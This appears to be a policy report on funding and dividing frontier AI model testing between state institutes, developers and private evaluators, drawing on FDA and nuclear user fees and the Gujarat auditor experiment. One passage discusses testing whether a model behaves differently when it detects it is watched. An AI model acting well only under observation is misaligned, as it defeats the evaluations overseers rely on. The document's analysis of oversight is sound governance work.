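A tax-funded institute loses no income by annoying a developer, but it has a reason to avoid embarrassing the legislators and ministers who set its budget. In practice, underfunding through neglect may do more damage than budget cuts made in retaliation. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) put CAISI's budget at $15 million, somewhat above the Associated Press figure, and considered it too small for systematic testing. Sexton wants Congress to authorise at least $100 million a year (about 30 cents per American), the amount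 in the original draft of the Great American AI Act. The Cato Institute judged that this sum would comfortably cover CAISI's forecast costs.

A user fee is a charge that a company pays to fund the public body that examines it. If the fee is voluntary, any developer can stop paying, so the tester has to keep all of them reasonably happy. Making the fee compulsory by law prevents any single developer from cutting the tester's income, although developers can still lobby together for a lower fee.

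An auditor that a developer hires directly has the most to lose by reporting honestly. An accounting firm with 500 clients loses little by offending one, but an AI evaluator that worked for all six companies in the White House accord could lose a sixth of its income or more.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares developers that fund their own evaluators with companies that pay agencies to rate their bonds. The public lost much of its trust in ratings paid for this way in the 2008 financial crisis.

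### Drug fees

Congress introduced fees for drug reviews in 1992, when companies and patients were complaining that the FDA took too long. According to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, a company now pays $4,600,753 to submit a new drug application with clinical data, and half that for one without. It also pays $416,857 a year for each approved product, up to a limit. In recent years, industry fees have covered nearly half of the FDA's budget and about two-thirds of its work on human drugs.

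The FDA sets its fees by dividing the total it needs to raise among the expected payers. For 2027 its base revenue rose by nearly 6%, to about $1.5 billion, yet the fee for each application fell by 1.7%. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) suggests staff cuts or a recovery in the number of applications as possible reasons. The FDA uses a ten-year average of applications so that one unusual year doesn't change the fee very much, but frontier AI has no comparable record to average.

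The fees came with deadlines. The FDA's *FY 2023* financial plan explains that the agency makes its commitments in a letter setting out performance goals. Review times fell by about half in the decade after 1992. The fees probably caused much of the drop because they paid for more reviewers, though the deadlines and better applications may also have helped.

Faster reviews may have made approved drugs less safe. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. The finding is also evidence about deadlines more than fees, since a tax-funded agency with the same deadlines would be just as tempted to rush approvals.

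Fees give a company little influence over any single FDA decision, because it pays for its application whatever the agency decides. Approval does add a yearly fee for the new drug, but the FDA sets its rates to raise a target sum, so an extra product mostly lowers other companies' fees.

Companies have more influence over the system as a whole. The law that authorizes the fees expires every five years, next in September 2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry, and it needs the renewal to keep paying its reviewers. An AI institute with a similar law would have to bargain with developers every few years over how fast it tests.

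### Nuclear fees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, must recover almost all its costs from the companies it regulates, except for some activities that Congress has excluded. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives a budget of $971.5 million, of which fees cover $818.8 million, or 84%.

About $188 million of this comes from charges for particular services, such as reviewing a licence application, mostly billed at $337 an hour. The rest comes from annual fees. The NRC divides the cost of regulating the 95 working reactors equally among them, so the annual fee for each is $5.554 million, plus $325,000 towards regulating spent fuel and closed reactors.

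A nuclear operator can't escape the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) annual fee by complaining about an inspector, because it needs its licence. But fees have not protected the NRC from politicians. Congress still sets its budget, and the agency expected to have about 121 fewer staff in its main programmes in 2026, mainly because of the government's resignation scheme and other voluntary departures. The loss of staff was the main reason the hourly rate it charges companies rose from $318, since its overheads are now spread over fewer people.

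Under hourly billing, the applicant pays for the regulator's delays. Reviews can still get faster, and the NRC reports that changes to its licence renewals greatly reduced the hours they take. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to adopt fixed deadlines and to cap its service fees. The caps took effect in August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they speed up reviews. They could also tempt a reviewer to stop asking questions once the fee reaches the cap.

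The NRC reduces fees for smaller payers. It charges developers of advanced reactors $154 an hour for certain work, and taxpayers cover $10.4 million that small companies would otherwise owe. Congress also limits a reactor's annual fee to its 2015 level plus inflation, currently $6.537 million. The cap protects operators from paying for a growing bureaucracy, but it could leave the NRC short of money if the agency discovered an expensive new risk.

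### Proposals to charge AI developers

Few proposals would have developers pay a state institute to test their models. The closest law is New York's, which requires large frontier developers to pay proportional shares of the cost of a new office in the state's financial regulator, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office will oversee compliance and receive incident reports, which costs much less than testing frontier models.

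The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, includes a fee that would cover only the cost of a register of large developers. Developers would pay for closer scrutiny by hiring auditors. The largest, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a verifier with a government licence.

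The bill bars a developer from tying an auditor's pay to the result of its yearly compliance audit, and from hiring an auditor in which it has a financial interest. Verifiers would have to report where their money comes from. These rules stop a developer from paying extra for a good report, but it could still hire someone more lenient next time. Sexton warns that verifiers could become rubber stamps for the companies that pay them. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so their main incentive to be careful would be the threat of losing their licence.

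The best-known proposal for industry funding came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed an American standards body that would test frontier models, at first voluntarily. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. He thought most of the money would have to come from industry, because the body would need to attract excellent staff and buy a lot of computing power, but he did not propose how to divide the cost.

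Peers' *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* reported that the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft praised Hassabis' proposal. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that the White House was considering a body similar to the one he proposed. In September, however, the accord had each company hire its own auditor. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Congress could fund such an agency with taxes or fees.

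Nguyen and colleagues would divide the funding by task. They want the writing of standards funded only by non-industry money, so that no company can influence the rules it has to meet. Developers would pay for testing tools that every evaluator could use. This division is sensible because a developer gains more from a weak standard than from a faulty tool. The proposal leaves open who would pay for the evaluations themselves, which are likely to be the largest cost.

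### Dividing $100 million among six developers

Suppose six developers must fund an institute that needs $100 million a year. Together they release 20 models and earn $100 billion in revenue each year, so the charge would be either $5 million per model or 0.1% of revenue. The companies and figures in this table are invented.

| Developer | Models a year | Share of computing power | Revenue | Charge per model | Equal levy | By computing power | By revenue |
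|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 40% | $50bn | $20m | $16.7m | $40m | $50m |
| B | 4 | 25% | $30bn | $20m | $16.7m | $25m | $30m |
| C | 4 | 12% | $12bn | $20m | $16.7m | $12m | $12m |
| D | 3 | 15% | $5bn | $15m | $16.7m | $15m | $5m |
| E | 3 | 6% | $2.5bn | $15m | $16.7m | $6m | $2.5m |
| F | 2 | 2% | $0.5bn | $10m | $16.7m | $2m | $0.5m |

The equal levy is hardest on F, taking 3.3% of its revenue compared with 0.03% of A's. It would be easier on companies that the FRONTIER Act treats as very large. A company that barely qualified would earn about $1.7 billion a year on average, and the levy would take 1% of that.

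A charge per model follows the institute's workload most closely, but a developer could avoid it by describing a new model as an update. If the developer paid only on release, the institute would also have a reason to withhold warnings, because it would lose $5 million whenever one persuaded a developer to abandon a model. Charging when the developer submits the model, as the FDA does with drugs, removes that incentive.

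Computing power is a rough guide to which models need the most testing, but a fee based on it would charge D, which trains large models but sells little, three times as much as a fee based on revenue. Developers also keep much of the information about their computing power private, and a more efficient training method could mean a small fee for a dangerous model. F would pay least under a fee based on revenue, which is also easier to check, at least for a company that sells only AI. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so officials would need a rule for how much of its revenue counts.

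If the scheme is voluntary and A leaves while the institute still needs $100 million, the other bills rise by 20% under the equal levy, 25% under the charge per model and 67% under the charge for computing power. Under the revenue rule they double, so B owes $60 million and may leave too. C's bill would then rise to $60 million, five times what it first agreed to pay. If the institute instead kept its revenue-based rates unchanged, it would lose half its budget when A left.

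In a voluntary scheme, then, charging by revenue is best for small developers but gives the largest developer the most power over the tester. When one of 95 reactors closes, by contrast, the annual fee for the others rises by about 1%. Nguyen and colleagues recommend multi-year funding commitments and guaranteed access to models, so that a developer can't quietly withdraw either. This would delay the problem until the commitments ran out. A compulsory fee would largely remove it, and the government could then charge by revenue without giving A a veto. If the fee had to stay voluntary, an equal levy would be safer, with taxpayers covering part of F's share as they do for small companies that the NRC regulates.

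### The Gujarat audit experiment

Some of the best evidence on what happens when companies pay their own auditors comes from Indian factories. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat. Plants there had to hire and pay an auditor to measure their pollution in three seasons each year.

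Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000. Prices were this low even though the rules already looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

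The economists randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor the economists picked at random. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

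To check audits under the old system, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the other 240 plants. They found that 29% of auditors' readings there falsely showed a plant meeting the standard. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, auditors reported 7% of readings over the limit, when 59% actually were. Most of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of that reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits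 of $7,300.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues warn that the gains might shrink over a longer period, for instance if the people doing the checks began to collude with the auditors.

The money in the pool came from funds the researchers had raised, not from the plants. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an auditor's income no longer depends on its client, but it did not test a levy. A compulsory levy should affect auditors in much the same way, since a plant that has to pay regardless of what the auditor finds can't threaten to withhold payment.

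### The same design with six developers

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen plausible evaluators, and fewer for any one subject. If three can test for biological risks and one has close ties to the developer, a lottery would choose between only two. The small pool matters less than it seems, because the benefit comes from taking the choice away from the developer, which a rota could do as well as a lottery. But changing evaluators every year would be wasteful if each new team had to learn how a developer trains its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to get to know a client.

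They also point out that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with few firms, but add that recent American history shows reputation alone is not enough, even in very concentrated markets.

Gujarat's checks on auditors would be harder to apply to AI evaluators. In Gujarat, the auditor and the college used the same equipment and procedures, so a large difference between their readings was good evidence of a false report. With an AI model, a difference may only mean that one evaluator is better at elicitation. A state institute could repeat a fifth of the tests, but a bonus for agreeing with the institute would encourage evaluators to copy its methods, including its mistakes. It would be better to base the bonus on finding planted flaws, which an accreditor could also use.

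A government could also try the reform on a small scale. Of the 20 models in the example, ten could get an assigned evaluator and ten an evaluator that the developer chose. If the chosen evaluators missed a serious problem in three models and the assigned evaluators in only one, chance could easily explain the difference. The government would need to combine several years of results, and the models and tests would change during that time.

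Making audits compulsory matters most. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, yet about 30% of the plants submitted none in a given year, though some had closed or were not eligible. An AI developer in a voluntary scheme could leave if it was assigned a strict evaluator.

The FRONTIER Act already contains much of what such a scheme needs. It would license verifiers, require the largest developers to use them and let the government order a further assessment to reproduce a finding. That assessment could serve the same purpose as the colleges' visits. The bill mainly lacks the central pool and the assigned auditor. Congress could add both by extending the bill's registration fee to cover verifiers' pay and having the Commerce Department assign verifiers to developers.

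## Criteria for dividing tests between public and private bodies

Even after settling who pays for testing, a government has to decide which tests its own staff should run. Two groups of researchers have proposed ways to divide the tests between public and private bodies, one based on how other risky industries divide the work and the other on what each test requires.

### Lessons from nine other industries

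In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine systems for auditing risky products and companies, counting evaluations as audits. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the European Union's system for large online platforms. For each, they recorded who developed the audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

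Public bodies did more of the work where a few companies dominated the market or an audit was "critical". Stein and colleagues call an audit critical if the product could badly harm outsiders, nobody understood the risks well, the company's claims were expensive to check, or the audit involved sensitive information. In aviation, public bodies take part in every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public officials check the auditors.

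Stein and colleagues derive a three-step procedure from these patterns. A government first asks whether an audit is critical. If it is, the work should go to a public body or to a private auditor chosen by a public body rather than by the developer. The government then asks who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could soon acquire them. A large number of routine audits favours private firms, provided the audits don't require sensitive information. Finally, the government picks the type of auditor that best fits both answers. For example, public bodies can be highly independent but are slow to add staff, while auditors selected by the developer are flexible but have a reason to be lenient.

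Stein and colleagues recommend direct government involvement in AI model tests that concern critical risks, require grey-box or white-box access and involve sensitive information. They would leave routine benchmarks and most audits of a developer's management and security to private firms under public oversight.

Stein and colleagues estimate how many people a public body would need to test AI. They divided the number of public audit staff in other industries by each industry's revenue, then applied the ratios to the American generative AI industry, worth $25 billion in 2024. Aviation had about 29 staff per billion dollars, which implies about 720 for AI. The ratio for medical devices implies about 160, and the ratio for nuclear cybersecurity about 1,670. Where officials mainly oversee private auditors, as with radio devices and company accounts, the implied number for AI is below 30. Stein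 and colleagues conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff if AI remains a critical, concentrated industry.

Revenue is a poor guide to the amount of testing needed, as the researchers who used it acknowledge. The nuclear figure is scaled up from just 36 people, who oversee a market worth about half a billion dollars. If AI revenue quadrupled and the number of frontier models stayed the same, this method would call for four times as many testers.

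Their other estimate, based on the tasks involved, is more useful. For a model that poses critical risks, they expected four tasks to take 10 to 100 person-months each: expert red teaming, capability elicitation, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its wider social effects. That adds up to 40 to 400 person-months per model. At that rate, testing 20 major models a year would take roughly 67 to 670 full-time staff. AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, is near the bottom of this range.

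The study describes how governments divide the work, but it does not measure how good the results are. Aviation regulators, for example, had a large role in certifying the Boeing 737 MAX and still misunderstood its software. The comparison is also of little use for classifying AI as a whole. It scores each field from 1 (low) to 3 (high) by averaging criticality with factors such as market concentration and scarcity of skills. Company accounts score 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while AI scores anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on assumptions about its risks. The three steps are therefore more helpful for sorting individual tests.

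### Four ways to develop a test

Thurnherr and colleagues published their method in January 2025. It covers only who should develop a test, although they note that whoever runs or interprets it may need to know how it was made. They compare four options:

- A state institute develops the test itself. This protects secrets and gives independence from developers, but it is expensive.
- The institute works with experts it hires. It gains specialist knowledge but has to coordinate the work.
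- An outside organisation develops the test with a grant. It has more freedom to experiment, and the public has less control over quality.
- The AI developer writes the test. It knows the model best, but it gains from an easy test.

The abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing among these options, but the section explaining them has eight headings. The first four criteria in the table concern the risk, and the rest concern the testing method.

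| Criterion | What a government should ask |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Who understands the subject, such as virology? |
| Sensitive information | Does the work require classified material or a security clearance? |
| Urgency | Could the harm come soon, and does a good test already exist? |
| Incentives | How important is it to prevent the harm, and who would gain from a weak test? |
| Model access | Do the test's makers need more access than the public has? |
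| Cost | Who can afford the data, experts and computing power? |
| Knowledge of the method | Who has the technical skill to draw out or inspect a model's abilities? |
| Verifiability | Could a public body tell if the test did not work? |

In their worked examples, Thurnherr and colleagues also consider how uncertain the risk is and how standardised the testing method is.

To divide tests between public and private bodies, a government first rules out organisations that can't develop a given test, perhaps because they lack security clearance or access to the model. Britain's AI Safety Institute did something similar in its early work by concentrating on serious risks for which it had built its own expertise or could find a partner.

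The government then chooses among the remaining candidates by considering who would work fastest and who is independent enough given the seriousness of the risk. If a candidate's interests conflict with the public's, the government also considers whether officials would notice a bad test, and how soon. A developer with a conflict of interest can therefore still write a test if others can easily check it.

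### Five tests sorted by both methods

Tests of nuclear weapons knowledge are the easiest to assign, because both methods give them to the state. The information is secret, a mistake could be catastrophic, and there are few enough frontier models for a public body to keep up. Secrecy is the deciding criterion because it rules out most private testers at the start. A developer can still do some of the engineering, as Anthropic did when it built its nuclear classifier with the NNSA.

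Testing for biological misuse needs more than one kind of tester. Thurnherr and colleagues would have a state institute develop tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the tests may need classified information and deep access. They would fund several outside groups to design uplift studies of whether a model helps people use unclassified information, and might also require developers to write tests that others can verify. Stein and colleagues' logic is stricter and implies that a public body should run the uplift studies or appoint the evaluator, because the possible harm is severe and uncertain.

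The main criterion for dividing tests is whether they involve classified information, but this is imperfect because even a list of unclassified laboratory problems could help an attacker. Thurnherr and colleagues assume that uplift studies need little special access to the model. That is true when the study uses a released product, but testing the model without its safeguards requires the developer's help.

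For tests of hacking ability, the deciding criterion is expertise, which is plentiful outside government. Thurnherr and colleagues would fund outside organisations to develop black-box tests of cyber misuse, and perhaps require developers to write some too. Stein and colleagues would leave routine benchmarks to private firms but involve a public body in deeper tests that could reveal new ways to attack. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators assessing misuse must be better than potential attackers at finding and exploiting ways to cause harm. That standard suggests a more precise division based on the attacker, since a good private team may well be better than ordinary criminals, but the NSA or Britain's NCSC may be the only credible testers when the threat is a foreign intelligence service.

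Testing how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being watched involves few state secrets, but it requires deep access, knowledge of how the developer trained the model, and skills that are rare outside AI developers. The developer is therefore the most capable tester, but it has the most to gain from a reassuring result. Verifiability is the deciding criterion here, because a model may behave well only because it has detected the test, and officials could not easily tell. Stein and colleagues' reasoning implies that a public body, or an evaluator it appoints, should run the test. Thurnherr and colleagues do not work through this example, but their criteria favour a state institute working with hired specialists. Under either approach, Apollo Research or METR could do the testing, but it would answer to the government rather than work at the developer's invitation.

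The security of a developer's systems matters because thieves could copy a dangerous model and remove its safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers promise to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from increasingly sophisticated thieves as the models become more dangerous. Stein and colleagues would leave most security audits to private firms because the profession is well established. They estimate that two to five people could test a developer's defences in a month. Thurnherr and colleagues designed their criteria for model evaluations, but applying them to security audits leads to much the same conclusion, since many firms have the skills and another team can repeat an attempted break-in.

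Even so, Stein and colleagues' evidence suggests an exception. At nuclear plants, public officials help to collect the evidence on cybersecurity and then judge it. If theft of a model could be similarly dangerous, officials should assess its developer's defences in the same way. As with hacking tests, the choice of tester depends largely on the likely attacker. A private firm can imitate a criminal gang, but an intelligence agency knows more about what foreign rivals can do.

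The two methods mostly agree on secret and routine work but differ on critical tests that a developer is best able to write. Stein and colleagues put independence first, so a government that lacks the skill should acquire it or appoint someone who has it. Thurnherr and colleagues put capability first and may accept the developer's test if officials can verify it. Their approach is more practical when a test is urgent, but it relies on officials being able to spot a weak test.

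### Secrecy, expertise and honest findings

Both methods treat sensitive information as a reason for state involvement, but other industries do not always divide the work that way. Stein and colleagues rate the information in medical software audits as low in sensitivity, yet the FDA is heavily involved. Private auditors assess radio devices, although Stein and colleagues rate that information as highly sensitive in an appendix. They call it less sensitive in the main text, so this example is weaker. A government can also have private specialists design the parts of a test that are not secret.

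Secrecy can also make the state's findings less trustworthy. Stein and colleagues consider public bodies potentially the most independent auditors, partly because they face public scrutiny, but a classified test gets very little of it. The state is the natural tester when secrecy is needed, but that secrecy removes one of the reasons for trusting it, especially when officials can stop publication, as they did with CAISI's reports. A government that keeps a test secret should at least let someone outside the responsible agency check it, such as the research centres the Federation of American Scientists proposes.

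The state must also be able to hire the experts. Stein and colleagues argue that public concern about a risk helps a government build up its staff. They measured that concern by counting Google News results. Their search term for AI was "AI foundation model", which many news stories about AI never use, so the count is weak evidence of public concern.

Their measure of scarce skills is also outdated. It uses average pay, which was about $150,000 to $182,000 for a deep learning engineer and $122,000 for an analyst in nuclear cybersecurity. By that standard, AISI's pay looks competitive, although AI companies can offer many times as much. Public concern may persuade a legislature to fund more testers, but the state may still be unable to match those offers. Where the state can't recruit enough specialists, appointing a private evaluator is more realistic than testing models itself, as long as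 a few officials can judge the results.

### Few buyers and few sellers

The argument that private testing is efficient usually assumes competition. Stein and colleagues measure how concentrated the AI industry is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each company's percentage share of the market and adds the results. They assume six developers, two with 25% each and four with 12.5% each:

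2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875

They class this as high. The market for testing could be even more concentrated. If only three firms can test for a particular biological risk and split the work equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 3,330.

There are so few developers and private testing firms that neither can easily replace the other. Price and quality then depend more on bargaining power than on competition. This concentration weakens the efficiency argument for private testing and leaves a public body with fewer models to examine.

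Private evaluators may still be better at some work because they can specialise in one risk, hire quickly and try methods that a cautious public agency would avoid. These are good reasons for a government to fund or appoint them, but they have little to do with competition, so they don't justify expecting a market to keep standards high without supervision.

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments spend two to four years helping to create a competitive market for evaluations, for example by funding projects and accepting some of new evaluators' legal liability. Once enough capable organisations exist, the state could concentrate on overseeing them. Taking on liability would help small evaluators enter the field but give them less reason to be careful, so governments should probably cover only honest mistakes.

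According to Stein and colleagues, public bodies in aviation, medicine and several other fields learned from their access to companies' information, wrote standard guidelines and gradually let private auditors do more. State AI institutes may be starting to do the same with the simplest tests. NAAIMES (2026) is a best-practice guide from their international network for current and prospective third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. Automated benchmarks are sensible tests to hand over early, because another evaluator can repeat them cheaply. But a government should be ready to take a test back if a new model makes the standard method unreliable.

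### The objection that testing does harm whoever does it

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction object to evaluating frontier models at all. They argue that testing makes people safer only if a bad result stops a dangerous model, and that most results have no such effect. They also object that developers can carry on until somebody proves a model is dangerous, when a company doing something this risky should have to prove that it is safe. In their view, evaluators also make developers look better supervised than they are, and draw money and talented people away from campaigns for binding laws. These objections apply to state institutes as well as private evaluators.

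Some supporters of evaluations share part of this concern. Leicht, who considers them an important part of safety policy, warns of a "normalization of inaction", in which people get used to alarming results that lead to nothing. The Belfer Center's study, which found few public responses to evaluators' findings, gives this some support. Testing can also cause harm directly. *Model Evaluations for Extreme Risks*, an early paper in favour of such tests, discusses how they could do unintended damage, and AISI's July incident came close to doing so.

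Defenders of testing reply that some binding laws now exist, such as the EU's AI Act. A law against dangerous models also depends on people who can recognise them, so experienced evaluators make such a law easier to pass and enforce. Testing does not have to leave the burden of proof on the public either. In 1938 Congress required American drug companies to show that new drugs were safe, and in 1962 it required them to show that the drugs worked. The companies now use trials to show both.

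This answers the claim that testing and regulation compete well, but it is weaker on the burden of proof. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* explains, precautions have to go beyond the abilities a test reveals, by an unknown margin. If developers had to prove that their models could not cause a catastrophe, today's tests would probably not be enough, and the most advanced work might have to stop. Many critics would welcome that. People who defend testing usually think a halt is unnecessary or politically unrealistic, so the two sides mainly disagree about how much risk to accept while the science improves.

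The objection is most persuasive where nobody has agreed what should happen after a bad result. A government can partly answer it by deciding in advance which results would delay or stop a release. The objection also matters slightly to the choice of tester, because the public may mistake a state institute's test for official approval of the model.

### How the three governments divide the work

The table compares the actual arrangements in December 2026 with those that the two methods suggest.

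| | Who tests | Who judges the results | Comparison with the two methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National-security agencies and CAISI for dangerous capabilities, and private evaluators mainly for conduct | Officials, often in secret, and the developers | The state does the most secret work, as both methods recommend, but developers still choose who examines their models' conduct. |
| United Kingdom | AISI, sometimes with tests that contractors helped to write | AISI, although the developer decides what to do | Public staff test for the most serious risks, as Stein and colleagues recommend, but they have no legal right of access. |
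| European Union | Mainly developers and the evaluators they choose | The AI Office, which can demand evidence and run its own tests | The public body has the legal powers that critical tests require, but far fewer staff than Stein and colleagues suggest. |

The American arrangement differs most from the methods in how it handles hacking tests. DiMolfetta reported that the NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. Under the methods, the government would keep tests based on secret attack techniques, but outside experts would do much more of the remaining work. The government would also appoint the evaluators who study a model's conduct, whereas the White House accord lets each company hire its own.

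Britain comes closer to the suggested division because AISI does much of the critical testing itself and pays outside organisations for some specialist work. The main weakness is that AISI can't require access to models.

The EU's AI Office can require access to a model but has few staff to examine it. It could partly make up for this shortage by appointing independent experts. Stein and colleagues recommend publicly appointed evaluators of this kind for critical tests.
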